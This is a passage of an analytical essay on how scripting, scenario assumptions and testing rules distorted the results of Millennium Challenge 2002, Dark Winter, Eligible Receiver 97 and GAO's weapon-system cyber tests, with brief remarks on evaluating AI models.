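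The main concept was "rapid decisive operations", which meant winning quickly by attacking an enemy's will and ability to resist instead of wearing down its forces. It relied on three other concepts. A permanent headquarters staff would be ready before a crisis began. "Operational net assessment" would combine intelligence on the enemy's forces, politics and economy to predict the effects of American actions. "Effects-based operations" would start from the behaviour Blue wanted from the enemy and use diplomatic and economic pressure as well as force to get it. According to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, the exercise tested whether American forces with these three in place could carry out rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy".

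The command's analysis plan defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, which left out rejection. Major General Dean Cash, who directed concept development at the command, took a tougher line at a Pentagon press briefing in September 2002, saying that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some had been dropped (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). But his directorate had both developed the concepts and designed the experiment. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by the red-team member Gary Anderson and his colleague Dave Dilegge, adds that the concept staff oversaw the Red, Blue and control groups. The staff could therefore overrule a result that reflected badly on a concept.

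General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had personally picked Van Riper as a "devious sort of guy". Before the exercise, Kernan told reporters that it would be "free play" and that Red could win.

### The opening strike

Blue gave Red until 27 July to meet eight demands, the last of which, according to Zenko, was surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue meant to attack whatever Red did. The American government had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war, and he decided to strike first. He kept his plans off the radio, sending sensitive messages by courier and signalling to aircraft with lights. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he intended to use rehearsed the attack over land, and Blue did not react. He attacked early the next morning, when a second group of American amphibious ships came through the straits.

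Red fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The salvo overwhelmed the ships' defences. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper told him the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

Other sources give different numbers. OODA Loop, drawing on the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, puts the whole target fleet at 16 ships, fewer than Zenko reports sunk. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged the damage for the exercise, and his list separates destroyed ships from those only out of action. The control group then ruled that Red had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The total depends on whose ruling a writer uses, and perhaps on whether a crippled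 ship counts as sunk.

Luck telephoned Kernan to say that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships". Paratroopers and marines were waiting at bases across the country to carry out a live landing, so Kernan felt he had little choice and told the control group to refloat the fleet. Zenko describes only one refloating. Anderson and Dilegge write that the controllers rebuilt the fleet several times, each time taking capabilities away from Red, until Blue could hold its own. By their account, the controllers promised Red that the analysts would take note of the earlier runs, but the analysts never did.

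### Van Riper's memo

Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander and stayed on as an adviser. On 12 August, three days before the exercise ended, he completed a 21-page memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon kept the memo secret until 2024, when it released part of the text in response to a request that a member of the archive's staff had filed eleven years earlier.

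The memo lists the limits on Red, and Van Riper judged how badly most of them would damage an assessment of the concepts. The most important limits follow.

| What the control group did | Its reason | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Barred attacks on Blue's forces as they moved into the Gulf before the start | Blue could not adjust its orders during that interval | Moderate |
| Barred major Red attacks from 9 pm to 9 am | Too few Blue staff to work around the clock | Significant |
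| Refused to let Red shoot down a transport and a tanker aircraft | The computer processing Blue's deployment was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Cut Blue's losses | Blue needed enough ships to continue | No single grade; he expected results to differ from those based on the models |
| Scripted Red's actions from 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings | Very significant |

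He rated one-sided news coverage in the game and the unexpected appearance of allies on Blue's side as minor problems, which makes his list more credible than if he had criticised everything equally. However, Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the concepts who set out to win outright and so expose their faults. His ratings also measure how far each limit spoiled the test, not whether Blue would have lost without it.

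The night-time limit took half of every day away from Red. Van Riper thought it had a significant effect because an enemy who must stop at nine each evening cannot put real pressure on a headquarters. The controllers rewrote the rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. In the last version, Blue could start a fight on land at night but Red could not. The control group's messages, which Van Riper quoted, do not support two later accounts of this rule. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night. Jones's 2024 *Washington Post* article on the memo, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, reports the one-sided rule as though it applied at all hours.

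The controllers and their superiors gave three different reasons for the ban on chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use the nerve agent sarin the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused because this did not match the "persona" the command had written for Red's commander. Van Riper replied in the memo that the persona clearly included being ready to use chemical weapons against an invasion. Red asked again on 1 August, and the controllers answered that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan said that troops in a real war would wait for a contaminated landing zone to clear, but the exercise had its transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

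The need to protect a 36-hour landing does not explain why the ban lasted for the rest of the exercise. The ban also removed part of the threat Blue was supposed to face. GAO described the exercise as a test against a regional power with the means to keep American forces out, and listed chemical and biological weapons among those means.

Van Riper's account of the ship losses shows how adjudication can go wrong. An umpire normally works out the damage from the attack. According to the memo, the control group instead started with the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise" and worked backwards to the damage. Its figure therefore contains no information about the strike, since it would have been the same if Red's missiles had hit half as many ships. Van Riper wrote that a sizeable gap between the models' results and the controllers' rulings continued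 throughout the exercise, for air and land forces as well.

A ruling on 5 August had a similar effect. Blue bombed a store of chemical weapons, and the control group ruled that the bombs had destroyed all the weapons and hurt nobody. Kernan and Cash later told reporters that a strike, probably the same one, would have spread the agent and caused horrific civilian casualties. The organisers had evidently learned something from Blue's mistake, but because of the ruling, Blue's commanders did not have to deal with the consequences.

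### Play after 29 July

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Blue had not weakened Red's defences enough for its airborne and amphibious landings, and the live troops could not wait. The controllers therefore planned to have Red's air-defence crews switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If that did not work, the controllers would turn off any defences that were left.

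The control group later scripted Blue's successes in more detail. On 5 August, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough strength to take four defended islands, and the control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them. When Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander in the simulation, the control group gave Blue his location every day until 9 August, the date of the death it had planned for him.

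The memo's most damaging example concerns operational net assessment. On 1 August Bell praised a planned special-forces operation against a terrorist group as evidence that the tool worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the plan came directly from a cell in the control group, and staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to connect it to the tool's database. If he is right, the organisers created the evidence for a concept they were supposed to be testing.

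Some of Blue's other successes are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded Blue's air forces, reported that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. Part of this success may well be genuine, because Blue had destroyed Red's best long-range air-defence missiles by 30 July. But controllers had ordered Red to switch on radars, so hitting them does not show that the aircraft could have found radars whose crews were trying to hide.

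### Errors in both directions

The computer models contained errors, some favouring Red and others Blue. After the opening strike, technicians discovered that a fault in the way they had linked the models prevented one type of Blue missile from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. This made Red's attack look more effective than it should have. The naval expert then repeated his assessment without any of the hits from air-launched missiles, which was generous to Blue because it assumed that Blue would have intercepted all of them. Only the cruiser *Antietam* changed status, and the fleet was still devastated.

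Blue's defence against ballistic missiles had the opposite problem. According to the memo, Blue fired 117 ship-launched interceptors, but the only suitable type was not due to enter service until 2008, in a first batch of 50. Even if that batch arrived a year early, Blue used 67 more than would exist. Van Riper warned that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from Blue's apparent success against the missiles. Blue also had an airborne laser and other equipment that the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007, while Red's staff had to justify each of Red's capabilities in detail.

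Two larger errors in Red's favour came out in September, and the expert's correction covered neither. Kernan explained that the real ships taking part had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The software moved the simulated fleet to match their positions, so ships that would normally stay beyond the horizon were suddenly within sight of the shore at about the time Red attacked. The organisers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model because they kept shooting at civilian traffic.

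If Kernan was right, these two errors matter far more than the one that led to the loss of the *Antietam*. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post highly critical of Van Riper, accepts this explanation as plausible but notes that the command's 752-page final report does not mention it as the cause of the losses. The post also repeats naval analyst Stuart Slade's claim that Van Riper cheated by inventing forces. The blogger thinks this somewhat less likely, and it fits poorly with the checks that Red's staff described.

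One restriction may have hurt both sides. The control group forbade attacks on Blue's forces before the start, so they reached the Gulf without losses. But this also put the fleet in one place, within Van Riper's range, on the first day.

### What the strike showed

The strike was strong evidence that Blue's warning system had failed. Cash said that operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all" and that "obviously, it failed". He could see both sides' plans, had watched the attack coming, and wondered why Blue's staff had not seen it too. The raw information was available, since an assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red's aircraft were training over water in a way that fitted a near-simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship. A working tool would probably have turned this into a warning. The conclusion does not depend on where the simulated ships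 were or whether their defences were on.

This evidence has limits. We can't infer from one prototype failure how often the finished tool would fail. Cash also said that Bell, unlike his staff, had sensed the attack from talking to other commanders, and Cash wondered why nobody had acted to prevent it.

The strike was much weaker evidence about how many ships a real fleet would lose. With the ships close to shore and their defences switched off, a large salvo would probably have sunk many of them even if a real fleet could have survived. The result therefore only slightly raised the odds that carrier groups are this vulnerable. Naval Gazing adds that small boats are poor weapons platforms because they have few sensors and little protection against helicopters.

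The Navy's complaint that it would never fight so close to land is only partly convincing. At the briefing, a reporter pointed out that the Navy said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters. Cash did not think this described the exercise fairly, but a fleet that has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz cannot stay far from shore. According to a commentary published by the U.S. Naval Institute in October 2002, distances in the strait are so short that large numbers of boats could circulate without revealing their purpose, but they probably could not hit all the major ships at once if the ships were manoeuvring.

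The organisers could easily have settled the question by simulating the attack again with the fleet over the horizon and its defences on, then moving the fleet closer in steps to see when it began to lose ships. Kernan described the chance to stop and repeat a run as one advantage of simulation, and said the command would prefer to test many of its concepts that way. Repeated runs would have given the Navy a range of estimates instead of a choice between 19 ships and four.

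### The organisers' case

Refloating the fleet was a reasonable decision. The exercise had about 17 days with live forces, and the war in Afghanistan limited how long the services could lend aircraft and ships. If play had stopped on the fourth day, nobody would have learned anything about the landings or the later phases. Zenko, a critic of the exercise, defended the refloating on these grounds when Jones interviewed him, and Naval Gazing notes that an early Red victory followed by a reset is common in military exercises. Schedules, safety and law restrict live tests of every kind, and tests of AI models have similar limits. A reset does no harm as long as the analysts keep and report the first result.

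More broadly, Kernan argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. In some parts, Kernan said, the organisers did not care whether Blue won. They wanted to know whether a commander could receive new intelligence, plan a raid and pass on orders very quickly, so they forced that situation to arise. This is a fair way to test a planning procedure. One system let the commander stay in contact with over 400 planners and other commanders while flying across the country, with a break of only about 15 minutes. This result did not depend on what happened to Red's air defences, though it might have been different if Red had been free to attack communications. Van Riper allowed that the exercise had perhaps helped to develop procedures and techniques.

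The claim that Red played out of character is harder to accept. Cash said that some of what Van Riper wanted to do "made no sense" for the commander the organisers had invented. When a control group overrules a player's choice as out of character, it replaces that choice with its own assumption about the enemy's intent. That is legitimate if the sponsor wants to know how its forces would do against a cautious enemy and says so, but the hypothesis in this case specified a determined one. Van Riper and the organisers contradict each other about what the persona allowed. If the command wrote the persona down, the text would show who was right.

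Kernan also rejected the charge that the organisers had arranged the outcome. "We did not preconceive anything," he told reporters. The command's final report, which became public about a decade later, contradicts him on the later stages. In passages quoted by Zenko, the command admitted that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this "ensured a blue team operational victury". Van Riper had written in August 2002 that the result had been "preordained" from at least 31 July. Neither statement proves that anyone intended this from the beginning, and the messages of late July look more like the work of people improvising under a deadline.

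In its introduction, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nonetheless calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". According to Jones, the report describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

Public claims about the results came before the analysis was finished. GAO stated in a review dated two weeks after the exercise ended that the exercise had "validated the results of earlier experiments". Nearly three weeks after that, Kernan said that his 200 analysts were still overwhelmed by the data. Anderson and Dilegge write that Van Riper went public because the command's deputy commander had declared the concepts validated. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, where he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said of effects-based operations that "it ain't ready yet".

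Myers concluded that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations at the desired scale, but would be able to within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the command's recommendations. Blue's victory could not support this forecast, because the controllers would have made Blue win whether the concept was good or bad. The scripting doesn't show that the concept was bad, either. The best evidence against any part of the concept comes from the first days, when operational net assessment missed an attack that Red was still free to make.

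A panel of the Defense Department's outside advisers reviewed the command's programme in the following months. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) states that an experiment can show that a concept is inadequate without itself being a failure, and that it fails "only if nothing is learned". The problems the panel suggested for future experiments included an enemy that tries to keep American forces out of its region, as Red had tried to do.

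### Unified Vision 2001

Van Riper had seen something similar a year earlier. In Unified Vision, the command's May 2001 exercise, he played the leader of a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. According to Zenko, the control group told him at a crucial point that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that American sensors would be able to find the missiles by the time of the imagined war.

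This was a more basic error than the later refloating. The concepts depended on very detailed knowledge of the enemy, and the controllers assumed that Blue had it when they decided the outcome. An exercise that makes this assumption cannot show that Blue would lack the knowledge. In 2002 the controllers did the same on a smaller scale when they gave Blue the location of Red's commander.

The command reported to Congress that Unified Vision had supported effects-based operations. Van Riper objected, and by Zenko's account he was promised that the next year's exercise would be honest and free. Myers writes that the command used the findings from Unified Vision to develop rapid decisive operations further. An assumption about future sensors may therefore have helped justify the concept that the 2002 exercise was meant to test.

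### The war game before Midway

Writers often cite a much older example, the Japanese navy's war game before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. According to a U.S. Naval Institute commentary, several Japanese carriers sank in the game, this offended the officers who had planned the battle, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings. The commentary presents this account as fact and cites no source.

The usual source is *Midway*, a book that two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published after the war. The book has some authority because Okumiya was an umpire at the game, but he was recalling it years later, after a catastrophic defeat that many people wanted to blame on someone. Historians have also found serious errors in Fuchida's account of the battle itself. In the book's version, which differs from the popular one, an umpire rolled dice and gave American bombers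 flying from Midway nine hits, which sank two carriers. The admiral presiding over the game, Matome Ugaki, cut the hits to three, so that only one carrier sank, and later allowed that one back into play too.

Even if this account is accurate, Ugaki's first ruling may have been sensible. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers with a bomb or torpedo, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. His figure of three hits was closer than the dice to what the Midway aircraft achieved. Returning a sunken carrier to the game is harder to defend, unless the players needed it to rehearse the next operation. That was also Kernan's reason for refloating his fleet.

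## Scenario assumptions and rules of testing: smallpox and network-attack exercises

The controllers of Millennium Challenge distorted its result by deciding who would win. Organisers can also mislead people without fixing the outcome, through the facts they supply for an exercise or the limits they place on the testers.

A scenario assumption is a number or fact the organisers supply, such as how fast a disease spreads. A rule of testing is a limit on what the testers may do, such as a deadline or a ban on attacking certain computers. Scripting means fixing the outcome whatever the players do.

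The difference determines how much of a result a reader can still use. When organisers publish a wrong assumption, anyone can substitute a better number and recalculate the result, much as the naval expert in Millennium Challenge reassessed the fleet's losses after technicians found the missile fault. A success under an overly strict rule still counts, because a team that broke in within a week could also have done it in a year. A scripted result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader can only discard it. Most exercises contain a mixture, so classifying a particular number or event is usually more useful than classifying a whole exercise.

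### Dark Winter, 2001

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. A biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and three other organisations had set up the exercise. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Smallpox kills about 30 per cent of the people who catch it. It no longer existed in nature, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most Americans had little or no protection.

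Nobody played the attackers in Dark Winter. In *Unprepared*, a book about how governments prepare for epidemics, Lakoff contrasts this with Cold War political games, in which a red team made the enemy's decisions. Dark Winter's designers supplied nearly everything about the threat, so their assumptions mattered more than they would have in a contest between two sides.

In the final script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the players meet three times, on fictional dates in December 2002. On 9 December, about eight days after unknown attackers released the smallpox virus, they learn of 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City. By 15 December there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. By 22 December there are 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out. The last projection is three million cases and a million deaths by 6 February.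 A note to the briefer calls these numbers "highly speculative".

### How many people each case infects

The toll depends mostly on the average number of people each patient is assumed to infect. The players heard that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, and that modern cities and travel would help the disease spread. The projection assumed slightly slower spread, with the total growing tenfold in each generation of about 17 days.

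According to Lakoff, Dark Winter's designers analysed 34 European smallpox outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and based their scenario on the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972. They had seen lower transmission rates, but chose this one because it would produce a "cascading crisis", not because it was the most likely. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* objects that the Yugoslav epidemic mainly struck marginalised Kosovan Albanians, and that their relative lack of public health services had made it hard to control. The transmission rate in that outbreak therefore reflects those conditions as well as the virus.

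*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) later made the most thorough comparison. It reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945 and counted how many people the first patients infected. The median was 2, and in over two-thirds of the outbreaks the number was 3 or less, but it ranged from 0 to 38. The largest outbreak had 134 cases. The paper also cites other published estimates, ranging from 3 to about 7.

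To see how much the choice matters, suppose that the attack infects *N* people and each case infects *R* others. Generation *n* then adds *N* × *R*ⁿ⁻¹ new cases. The projection in Dark Winter started from about 3,000 cases, which gives these running totals:

| People infected by each case | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 39,000 | 120,000 |
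| 6 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 129,000 | 777,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 33,000 | 333,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 13 | 3,000 | 42,000 | 549,000 | 7,140,000 |

The row for an *R* of 10 nearly reproduces the projection that the players saw. Lowering *R* to 3 divides the final total by 28, and lowering it to 2 divides it by 74. With 30 per cent mortality, deaths fall from a million to 36,000 or 13,500. The effect is so large because new cases in the fourth generation depend on the cube of *R*, so doubling *R* multiplies them by eight. Doubling the number of people infected in the attack only doubles the toll.

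A model published later in 2001 by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed the same sensitivity. One of its tables, *Estimates of cumulative total smallpox cases after 365 days without any interventions*, starts with 10 infected people. After 180 days there are 2,190 cases if each person infects 1.5 others, and 2.2 million if each infects 3. After a year the higher rate gives 774 billion cases, over a hundred times the population of the world, because the calculation assumes an unlimited supply of people to infect. That figure is plainly not a forecast, but Dark Winter's three million came from the same kind of arithmetic, stopped after four generations.

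### Was the high rate defensible?

The designers had a reasonable argument for going above the historical average. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out on its *Dark Winter* page that smallpox has never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. Most people in the outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues reviewed had been vaccinated in childhood, although few had kept their vaccination up to date. Those outbreaks also ended partly because doctors isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, so the median of 2 reflects these measures as well as the virus.

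Rates above 10 have also occurred. In hospital outbreaks where doctors failed to recognise the first patient, Bhatnagar and colleagues found a median of 15 infections. Where doctors did recognise the first patient, the median across all settings was 1. Smallpox victims normally fall ill 9 to 17 days after exposure, and in Dark Winter the CDC confirmed smallpox eight days after the attack. The authorities therefore recognised the outbreak about as early as anyone could, so much of the later spread should have been at the lower rates.

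However, most of the historical outbreaks began with a single traveller. By 22 December, the script has 1.6 million people to trace, at 100 contacts for each patient, a task the players' briefing calls "effectively impossible". Tracing might therefore not have worked as well as it did in a German or British town in the 1960s.

A rate between 2 and 7 therefore seems easier to defend than 10, and a wide range is easier to defend than any single number. The evidence doesn't support 10 new infections from every case in every generation. In the script, the authorities close schools nationwide, shoppers desert the malls and states restrict travel. All of this should reduce contact between people, yet the projected growth stays at tenfold until February. The designers had the European figures in 2001, so the projection is an overstatement if anyone reads it as a best estimate.

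### Vaccine, attackers and a partly scripted shortage

Dark Winter's designers assumed 12 million doses of vaccine, the top of the 7 to 12 million range that the Center for Health Security gives for the real supply at the time. On this point, the exercise slightly understated the danger.

Whether 12 million doses would have been enough depends on other assumptions. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a CDC paper, reports that authorities in past outbreaks had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. In its model, if an attack infected 100 people, each case infected 3 others, and quarantine and vaccination began on day 30, there were 4,200 cases and about 9 million doses were needed. If each case infected 2 others, there were 1,548 cases and 3.3 million doses were needed, even with a start on day 45. The existing stock would have covered both scenarios.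 But the paper's 95th percentile for the first scenario was 29 million doses, and Dark Winter's attackers infected about thirty times as many people as the attack in the model.

Other researchers' models disagreed in much the same way. A 2008 review, *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, found that their policy implications "differed widely" because the models made different assumptions about how smallpox spreads, some of which nobody had carefully checked.

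The designers also gave the attackers the virus and the ability to use it. Their script contradicts itself on how hard this would be. According to one briefing, a group that already had the virus would face "no major technical problems". According to a later memo, producing a weapon from it would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist organisation, so the culprit was probably a state or a state-sponsored group. Neither statement gives a probability of attack. Donald Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre, had said in 1999 that an attack was unlikely but would be a catastrophe, which fairly describes a worst-case bound.

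Part of the shortage was also close to scripted. On the first evening, the players considered three plans for distributing vaccine, which would leave 8.9 million, 6.1 million or 1.4 million doses. At the next briefing, they learned that the authorities had begun with contacts, essential workers and the armed forces, as in the most sparing plan. Political pressure had then pushed the authorities to release far more, and 1.25 million doses remained, fewer than under the most generous plan. Governors might well behave like this in a real epidemic, but it meant that the players gained nothing by rationing carefully. Lakoff writes that no decision could have averted disaster. Officials who watched Dark Winter could learn what a shortage might feel like, but not which vaccination policy works best.

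### What the designers said it was for

The designers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they were not forecasting an epidemic. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes an exercise built to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack. The Johns Hopkins centre now calls the exercise a "teaching and training resource" with fictional inputs.

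For that purpose a severe scenario makes sense, because a mild outbreak would not have forced anyone to decide who gets the last doses. Several of the exercise's lessons also hold at any infection rate, so they do not depend on the scenario's three million cases. The players could not agree whether the president or the governors should control the National Guard. The health secretary had the legal power to issue federal quarantine rules but had never done so. Hospitals had few isolation rooms and no spare staff.

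The reply is weaker as a defence of the numbers. The centre now describes the inputs as fictional, but the players heard the figure of 13 to 20 as a historical fact. The designers also wanted to "catalyze actions", in a phrase Lakoff quotes, so they were trying to persuade officials as well as train them. He describes a congressional hearing at which the committee chairman, who had just watched a video of the exercise, asked how the players had got the epidemic under control, and his staff told him that they had not. One slide warned that the numbers were speculative, but this was unlikely to have much effect on someone watching simulated news footage of dying patients.

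The exercise gained much more attention after September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. The United States later planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and described Dark Winter as the gravest of the outbreak scenarios. Officials deciding on such a plan needed a best estimate of the threat, because the vaccine itself can kill. The Dark Winter script put the rate of serious, possibly fatal complications at up to one in 5,000 people, which would mean up to about 2,000 cases among 10.5 million.

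### Eligible Receiver 97

In Dark Winter the attack existed only on paper. In Eligible Receiver 97, an American military exercise in June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into working Defense Department networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997), the order that activated the staff's crisis team, calls the exercise "no-notice", meaning that participants had no advance warning. This made the defenders' reactions more realistic than if they had had a week to prepare.

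*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) is the fullest account based on the declassified documents. The red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. It used off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools commonly available on the internet. The scenario consisted of attacks on civilian infrastructure, attacks on military command networks, and physical attacks by terrorists and special forces.

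These parts were real to different degrees. The intrusions into military networks happened and significantly affected commanders' ability to control their forces. Role-players apparently staged the hijacking of a ship, the *National Pride*, at sea. The attacks on satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages, were fictional. The attacks on the power supply seem to have been fictional too. A planning document lists over a dozen attacks on power systems among the exercise's invented events, and the history that Martelle quotes describes a scenario in which hackers strike power grids and emergency phone lines in eight American cities. Martelle, however, writes that the red team "demonstrated the ability" to compromise civilian infrastructure networks.

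The result shocked officials. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which eventually developed into US Cyber Command. Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, thought the exercise had understated the threat. He said that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day, although his team had played only about 30 per cent of what it could have.

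He may be right, at least about hostile states, which would not have limited themselves to public tools. But his 30 per cent is the share of its plan that the team used, and nobody tested what the rest would have achieved. The first moves in an attack plan are often the best. Abernethy and the head of the red team, Michael Sare, have campaigned for years to publicise the exercise as a warning, so they are not neutral judges of it.

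A sceptic could argue that the exercise overstated the threat, for two reasons. The red team used simple tools, but its members were NSA specialists who knew which weaknesses to look for, and a criminal with the same software might have got much less far. And if the power cuts were part of the scenario, the exercise showed that a team could break into the Pentagon's computers, but not that anyone could black out eight cities.

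For many years outsiders could not settle such questions because the documents were secret. The National Security Archive posted the final observation report only in February 2021, more than 23 years after the exercise. Such secrecy makes it harder to correct both overstated and understated threats, because people who believe the findings cannot show their evidence to sceptics, who therefore cannot identify the assumption they doubt.

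The firmest findings concern the defenders. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps reported that it was hard to tell criminal activity from a directed attack, and therefore to decide whether the military or the police should respond. This problem would exist even if the intruders were only competent. Solar Sunrise, a real intrusion a few months later, also showed that the military's arrangements for responding were inadequate. Byron noted that the design of the exercise limited the role of the joint staff's planning officer, a flaw that may have made the defence look worse than it was.

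### Weapon systems, 2012–2017

A single exercise like Eligible Receiver can't establish whether the defenders performed unusually badly. Two decades later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on test reports from many programmes. Military testers had tried to break into weapon systems still in development, including aircraft, ships and missiles. In nearly all the major programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017, they found vulnerabilities that could make a mission fail.

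The test teams often got in easily. One team of two people gained access to a system in an hour and full control in a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams used default passwords they found on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them when installing the software. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

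The defenders often did not notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed by itself. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test.

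The time it takes to guess a password is less informative than it sounds. A Defense Department test official told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system, so whether a password lasts hours or days makes no real difference. The password guessed in nine seconds was bad, but the system would not have been secure even if guessing it had taken a week.

### Why GAO thought the tests too easy on the systems

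GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the department knew about were probably only a fraction of the total, because the rules of testing held the testers back in ways that would not apply to a real attacker:

- Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system.
- Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every other way.
- Most used basic to moderate techniques and left out special components such as industrial control systems. None of the tests that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.
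- One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon used. Another could not attack through classified networks.
- Some teams had to simulate a weapon's connections to other systems.

Some officials in charge of the weapons complained that the tests instead favored the testers, by giving them more information and access than an adversary would have. The testers replied that adversaries have more time and money, and that inside information helped a short test imitate a moderate or advanced attacker.

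A foreign intelligence service might spend a year stealing a system's design documents, so a programme office can reasonably save testers that year by giving them the documents at the start. But if a real attacker could never have obtained the documents, the test overstates the threat. One assessment found that a system kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but not insiders or people with physical access, such as visitors touring a ship. The danger to that system depends heavily on whether an enemy can get someone on board.

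The objection has little force against the simplest findings, because no one needs secret design documents to look up a default password.

Inside information also changes what each result means. Suppose that half of all systems are weak, in the sense that a determined attacker without inside help could take them over within a year, and that the rest are strong. The rates at which testers break in are invented for illustration:

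| Short test | Testers break into weak systems | Testers break into strong systems | Chance the system is weak after a break-in | Chance it is weak after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inside information | 60% | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| With inside information | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

If testers break in without help, an attacker could too, provided the testers are no more skilled than the attacker. Their failure would be only mildly reassuring, since they may just have run out of time. Giving testers help makes a break-in weaker evidence that an attacker could succeed, but makes a failure much more reassuring. Evaluators who test AI models on simulated company networks face the same choice when they decide how many hints and how much time to allow.

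GAO's findings also have limits. Its auditors looked at systems in development, and contractors may fix some flaws before the weapons enter service. GAO also warned that its examples were specific to particular systems, and that untested systems were not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones. The tests can show that someone could take over a missile's computer, but not that any country intends to try.

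### Adding up the errors

All three cases contain errors that overstate the threat and errors that understate it. These don't necessarily cancel out, and the direction of some depends on which attacker the estimate is about.

| Feature | Type | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter: 10 infections per case | Assumption | Overstates the toll, by a factor of 28 if the true rate is 3 |
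| Dark Winter: 12 million doses | Assumption | Slightly understates the toll if the real stock was smaller |
| Dark Winter: rationing fails | Close to scripting | Gives no evidence about rationing |
| Eligible Receiver: public tools only | Restriction on testers | Understates what a hostile state could do |
| Eligible Receiver: NSA specialists as attackers | Assumption about skill | Overstates what ordinary criminals could do |
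| Eligible Receiver: blackouts in eight cities | Scripted, as far as the documents show | Gives no evidence about the power grid |
| Weapon tests: 41 hours | Rule | Understates what a patient attacker could do |
| Weapon tests: inside information | Rule that helps the testers | Overstates the danger from attackers who could not get it |

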